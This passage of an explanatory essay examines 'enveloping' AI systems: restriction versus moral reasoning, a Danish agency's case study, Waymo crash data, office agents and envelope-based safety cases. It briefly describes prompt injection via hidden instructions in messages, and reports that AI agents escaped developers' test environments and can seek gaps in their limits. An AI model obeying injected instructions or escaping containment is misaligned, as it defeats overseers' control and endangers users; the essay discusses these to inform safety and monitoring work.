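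The Aristotelian argument is more about what people should call these machines than about which ones they should use. A hospital manager could accept all of it and still want to know whether patients fare better with EthEl's rule than without it. Sison and Redín themselves recommend deciding case by case how to design and use AI, an approach they connect with Aristotle's practical wisdom. Formosa and Ryan hold a similar view.

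### Restriction combined with moral reasoning

Most of this literature is less polarised than the original exchange. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and classed one as supporting moral machines, two as opposing them and seven as neutral. A single reviewer found the papers by searching and following citations, so these numbers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

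One compromise is to restrict the moral reasoning itself. Formosa and Ryan divide level 3 into machines that can handle moral problems in one domain and machines that can handle them anywhere, and think only the first kind is feasible soon. Poulsen proposes "limited moral freedom", under which a robot makes moral decisions only in situations its designers have specified, and safety always comes first. Poulsen's example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, out of respect for the user's independence, but takes control back before a collision. A surgical robot would not get this freedom, because changing plans during an operation could injure the patient. The wheelchair is not a very persuasive example, since a switch and a proximity sensor could do the same job without moral reasoning.

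Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, include moral limits among the restrictions on an AI system. To keep people in control of AI systems and morally responsible for them, they extend the operational design domain into a moral operational design domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can drive nails or injure someone, but only the first use lies inside its moral domain. For a program that scores job applicants from video interviews, designers would have to consider the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to control how they present themselves, and then say openly how these fit together. This approach addresses which functions people should give to a machine, a question that Robbins's five items leave open.

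Some of these limits are easy to enforce. Geofencing keeps a drone out of a forbidden area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because nobody can measure everything that matters, and people disagree about what does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries will stay imprecise, and conclude that people, not the AI, must decide when a system may cross them. But they also say that nobody should bear responsibility for something they lack the ability and authority to control. A driver warned at the last second has the authority to steer but hardly any ability to. In such an emergency, their approach faces the same difficulty as Robbins's, and people must either decide in advance or leave the decision to the machine.

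In a review of ways to make connected devices behave ethically, Loke treats enveloping and programmed ethics as complementary. Programmers struggle to write rules for every situation a device might meet, and enveloping makes a complete set of rules more feasible by reducing the number of situations. Loke also warns that enveloping can restrict devices whose value comes from their connections, and says that its success with ethical problems is "still to be proven". The review is little more favorable to programmed ethics, because it remains unclear who should choose the rules and whether a device can tell which one applies.

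### Models trained on written values

AI developers have started giving their models values without waiting for philosophers to agree. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long document that explains the values it wants them to have and sets a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Companies now sell these models for many kinds of work, so Winfield's remark about laboratory prototypes no longer describes the field. Formosa and Ryan had already suggested that a neural network trained on ethical data might qualify for level 3 if it could adjust its behaviour to new situations. They expected general-purpose moral agents to take longer to develop than narrow ones.

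However, level 3 requires an explicit ethical agent to act on its judgements, not just discuss values. A model might label an act harmful when asked about it, but still carry it out during a task. Sison and Redín make a similar point about people, using Aristotle's example of the weak-willed person who knows what is good but does not do it.

That possibility partly supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins, because a model's good answers to moral questions can't replace guards and limits on access. Training on values may still be useful, since the same model might behave worse without it. Restriction also might not be enough for such models. Customers want them largely because they can use many tools in situations nobody has listed in advance, and some AI agents have already escaped the test environments their developers built to contain them.

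## Three tests: a government agency, driverless cars and general-purpose agents

### Eight projects at the Danish Business Authority

Until 2021, writing about envelopment consisted mostly of arguments and invented examples. Asatiani and colleagues then studied how the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees, kept opaque programs under control. The agency keeps an online register of some 809,000 companies, which together file about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a machine-learning laboratory to help its case workers check these documents. The researchers interviewed staff between August 2018 and October 2020 and examined eight projects. One estimates whether a newly registered company is committing fraud, and another whether somebody has signed a company's founding document.

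Nobody at the agency was trying to follow Floridi or Robbins. The researchers noticed the resemblance while sorting their interviews, and only then used Robbins's five items to organise their findings.

The clearest case is the signature detector, a neural network that estimates the probability that a document in an image is signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document. Its training had covered only scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency added a filter to remove images that are not photographs of paper documents before they reach the detector. This simplifies the detector's surroundings without improving the detector itself, which is what Floridi meant by enveloping. But the agency learned that it needed the filter only because the evaluator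 tried an unrelated picture, whereas Robbins wants people to know the possible inputs beforehand.

The agency also controls what its models learn from. Data scientists and case workers meet regularly to review each model's performance and decide when to retrain it, rather than letting it learn continuously from incoming data. A case worker explained that old examples become outdated because fraud moves between industries. Bakeries had once committed a lot of fraud, but the fraudsters had since moved on to flowers or computers. The laboratory also had to work on the models' inputs. A program that reads identity documents did badly on photographs that people had taken in any light and against any background, but rotating the images helped.

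Case workers form the last part of the envelope. They check the decisions that the models suggest, partly for legal reasons. A company that the agency dissolves can sue the agency, which must then document in court why it acted. If a person made the decision, the law requires only that person's reasons. The other reason for using case workers is that checking is often easy. When a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can say that they looked at it and found no signature, without having to explain the neural network.

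This gets around opacity well when anyone can see whether the output is right. It works less well for fraud, because a case worker has to investigate to detect it. If they merely adopt the model's suspicion, the reasons they give in court are not really their own.

Case workers can also change the threshold at which some models raise a flag, or mute a model. They muted one whose output they could not use, and the laboratory took it down and retrained it. Asatiani and colleagues conclude that people must maintain an envelope for as long as the system runs, because a boundary that fitted last year's documents may not fit this year's.

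The researchers saw the agency envelop boundaries, training data, inputs and outputs, but heard no discussion of function. They attribute this to regulations, which had already fixed what each system was for. The head of the laboratory came close to the subject in one interview, saying that models using data on individual incomes, which are secret in Denmark, needed extra governance so that the agency would not go beyond its initial intentions. Function is also an open question for the program that predicts bankruptcies, because consultants outside the agency use it and the agency is not responsible for what they do with it.

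Asatiani and colleagues are less committed to opaque models than Robbins is. They advise managers to make a serious effort to find an interpretable model before enveloping an opaque one. They rely on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that when training data are limited, many different models usually predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is interpretable. If such a model exists, an opaque one has no advantage that would justify the work of building an envelope.

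The study covers one public body, and a private company with other aims might behave differently. It could not follow the long-term effects. It relies on interviews, observation and project documents, and does not compare error rates with and without the envelopes. The agency also half-funded one of the researchers, a doctoral student. The study is good evidence that an organisation can work this way, but weak evidence of how much harm the envelopes prevented.

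Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who co-wrote that paper, later studied three other organisations with new colleagues: an Australian state tax office, an Australian hospital's emergency department and a large American conglomerate. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) did not test envelopment, but one of its findings suggests that an envelope that depends on people watching can fail without any fault in the machine. The hospital was piloting a program to warn nurses when a waiting patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its designers assumed that nurses made regular rounds of the waiting area, as the official procedure required, but the nurses were too busy to make them.

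The conglomerate restructured documents and workflows so that its program could read them more easily, which is a form of envelopment. In all three organisations, specialists had to teach data scientists about the work and learn from them what the model could and could not do. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues expect this teaching to continue indefinitely, because both the work and the model keep changing. They say their findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their system is built. An organisation that buys a ready-made chatbot may have little influence over how explainable it is.

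### Robotaxis on shared roads

No city has built the envelope that Robbins describes for driverless cars. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers would have to stay off the road, signs and lane markings would transmit signals, and the cars would be unable to leave the zone. Robbins concludes that using the cars would be unethical because this is so hard to arrange. The paper came after two people died in 2018 in separate crashes of cars that AI was driving. Robbins criticizes Tesla for telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without telling them in what conditions the system was fit to drive.

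Robotaxis address that complaint by having a definite operational design domain. Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers without a driver, but only within mapped areas of certain cities. Inside those areas, however, the cars still encounter everyone Robbins wanted to exclude, so the range of inputs they must handle remains open.

The cars have nevertheless crashed much less often than human drivers do. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with human crash rates for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence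 interval 87–99%), and none of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study also found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, so the gains extend to people whom Robbins's envelope would have removed from the road.

This study came from Waymo, as did the earlier research, according to TechSpot. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human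 rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These figures depend on some judgement. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported, so the researchers had to decide which robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They counted 22% of the 736 crashes left after cleaning the data. Insurance claims avoid this difficulty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All these figures cover only Waymo, because its competitors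 do not publish the driverless mileage that outsiders would need to calculate their crash rates.

Such a record can't replace knowledge of the rare events the cars might encounter. Suppose a type of failure happens on average once in 100 million miles. If these failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in 56.7 million miles is e^(−0.567), or about 57%. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, and over that distance the chance falls to e^(−2.713), or about 7%. But failures in a fleet may not be independent. The cars share much of their software, so a power cut that put out every traffic light in a city could confuse hundreds of them within minutes, and a low average crash rate would give little warning of this.

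For ordinary driving, though, the record is better evidence than a list of inputs. A person could know everything that might appear on a road and still not know how often the car would hit it. Robbins doubted that anyone could measure whether an open-ended machine does less harm than people, especially before its release. Carmakers found a way to measure this in stages, first with a human driver on board, then without one in a few places, and then in more places.

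The envelope is still necessary, but its purpose is now to keep the cars in conditions like those in which they built up their record, rather than to ensure that people can foresee every input. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is a reason not to assume that the record will carry over to a new city, let alone to snow, so each extension of the domain needs its own evidence.

Robbins replies that "No utilitarian calculus can change the disturbing idea" that a car may hit somebody for reasons nobody knows. Pedestrians have not agreed to take that risk, but they have not agreed to share the street with drunk or drowsy drivers either, and those drivers hit more of them. Banning robotaxis because their inputs are open-ended would probably lead to more injuries, so Robbins's condition is too strict here. It is still sensible when a company is new or enters a new city, because there is no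 safety record yet.

### An agent in the office

General-purpose agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many kinds of tasks and have no fixed list of inputs or outputs. Neither Floridi nor Robbins expected to face anything like them soon. Robbins wrote in 2019 that general AI was "not even on the horizon" and compared debating its ethics to debating the ethics of eating unicorn meat.

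That forecast was wrong. The agents on sale in late 2026 write and run programs, search the web, handle correspondence and analyse data, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robbins describes general AI both as a machine that outperforms people at just about any task and as one that performs many different tasks, has a variety of outputs and accepts unlimited inputs. Current agents still fall short of the first description but fit the second, which is the one that matters because those features rule out an envelope.

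Robbins's claim that nobody should use a machine without an envelope does not depend on the forecast, so it could still be right. But it is much more demanding than it was in 2019, when it ruled out a machine that did not exist. Following it today would mean giving up tools that many people use at work.

A company that gives an agent access to its email and code can answer Robbins's five questions only poorly. The training data are an enormous collection of text that the company has never seen. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train the models behind such agents on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. The supplier may also change the model without notice, so even a good answer may not stay true. The agent's function, "help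 with office work", is at least as vague as "wash dishes".

The inputs include any message that anyone sends to the company. Some senders may hide instructions in their messages for the agent to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. A dishwasher doesn't face inputs designed to make it fail. The boundaries are also hard to state in full, although the company can list the accounts and folders that the agent may open. The agent's emails can go to anyone in the world, and if it can run code, it may be able to reach systems that nobody thought to list.

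That leaves the outputs, which Robbins says must be harmless if the inputs are open-ended. Restricting an agent to text does not limit the consequences of its outputs. Robbins's jacket adviser also produced only text, but it could give just two answers. An office agent might write a meeting summary, an order for a thousand chairs, a message that gives away a client's secrets or a command that deletes a database. The effect also depends on where the text goes. On a screen it has no effect until somebody reads it, but a mail server sends it and a command line carries it out.

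The company can set limits by controlling what the text is connected to. Lee and colleagues list several such restrictions: a system may be unable to send commands to industrial equipment, reach outside networks or run tools not on an approved list. They distinguish these from limits in the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Training a model on written values can support only limits in the model.

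The agent might draft emails that a person sends and propose code changes that a person accepts. This is the Danish arrangement again, but the checking is much harder. Checking a page for a signature takes a moment, while reviewing a long code change may take hours. The agent saves employees less time if they review everything properly, but if they approve whatever it proposes, the human check is only a formality, like the nurses' rounds.

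A safety record would also be harder to build for a general-purpose agent than it was for robotaxis. Crashes can be counted per mile and compared with figures for human drivers, and other people usually notice a serious one. Office tasks have no common unit like the mile, and a leaked file may go unnoticed for months. A company could collect useful statistics on a narrow task that the agent repeats thousands of times, such as sorting invoices, but these would be little help in predicting how safely it would handle an unfamiliar job.

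### Safety claims that depend on an envelope

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to work out how such arguments could apply to AI. Traditional safety cases depend on a system following a specification and changing little after approval. AI models don't reliably do either, so many of the claims Lee and colleagues recommend are conditional.

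The simplest conditional claim is close to Robbins's idea of boundaries. For example, a company might argue that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. An envelope-constrained claim also covers what happens when the system leaves the conditions in which it is safe. The developer first tests the system to find a range of operation within which it performs acceptably or its failures remain tolerable. While the system runs, a monitor checks for behaviour outside that range. If the monitor detects any, the system moves to a safe state by stopping, continuing in a reduced form or handing over to a person.

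This suits open-ended machines better than Robbins's condition does, since nobody has to list every input in advance. But it requires a monitor that can detect problems and a safe state the system can reach in time. A robotaxi in unexpectedly heavy rain might measure the rain and pull over. For an office agent, a monitor could easily detect the use of an unapproved tool or a burst of a thousand emails. One ordinary-looking email containing a damaging mistake would be harder to detect, and stopping the agent afterwards would not unsend it. Some actions therefore need a person's approval before they happen, however good the monitor is.

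The agent may also get past the limits themselves. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment in July. Unlike a dishwasher, a capable agent can look for a way out and find gaps that its developers missed. Anyone who makes an envelope-constrained claim about such an agent therefore needs evidence from people who have tried to break the envelope, and ideally from tests in which agents try too.

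Such evidence also goes out of date. If a supplier updates the model or a company connects a new tool, the earlier tests may no longer apply, and somebody has to validate the envelope again. At most a tenth of the safety-case studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connect their claims to monitoring after release and to decisions about how to respond to changes.
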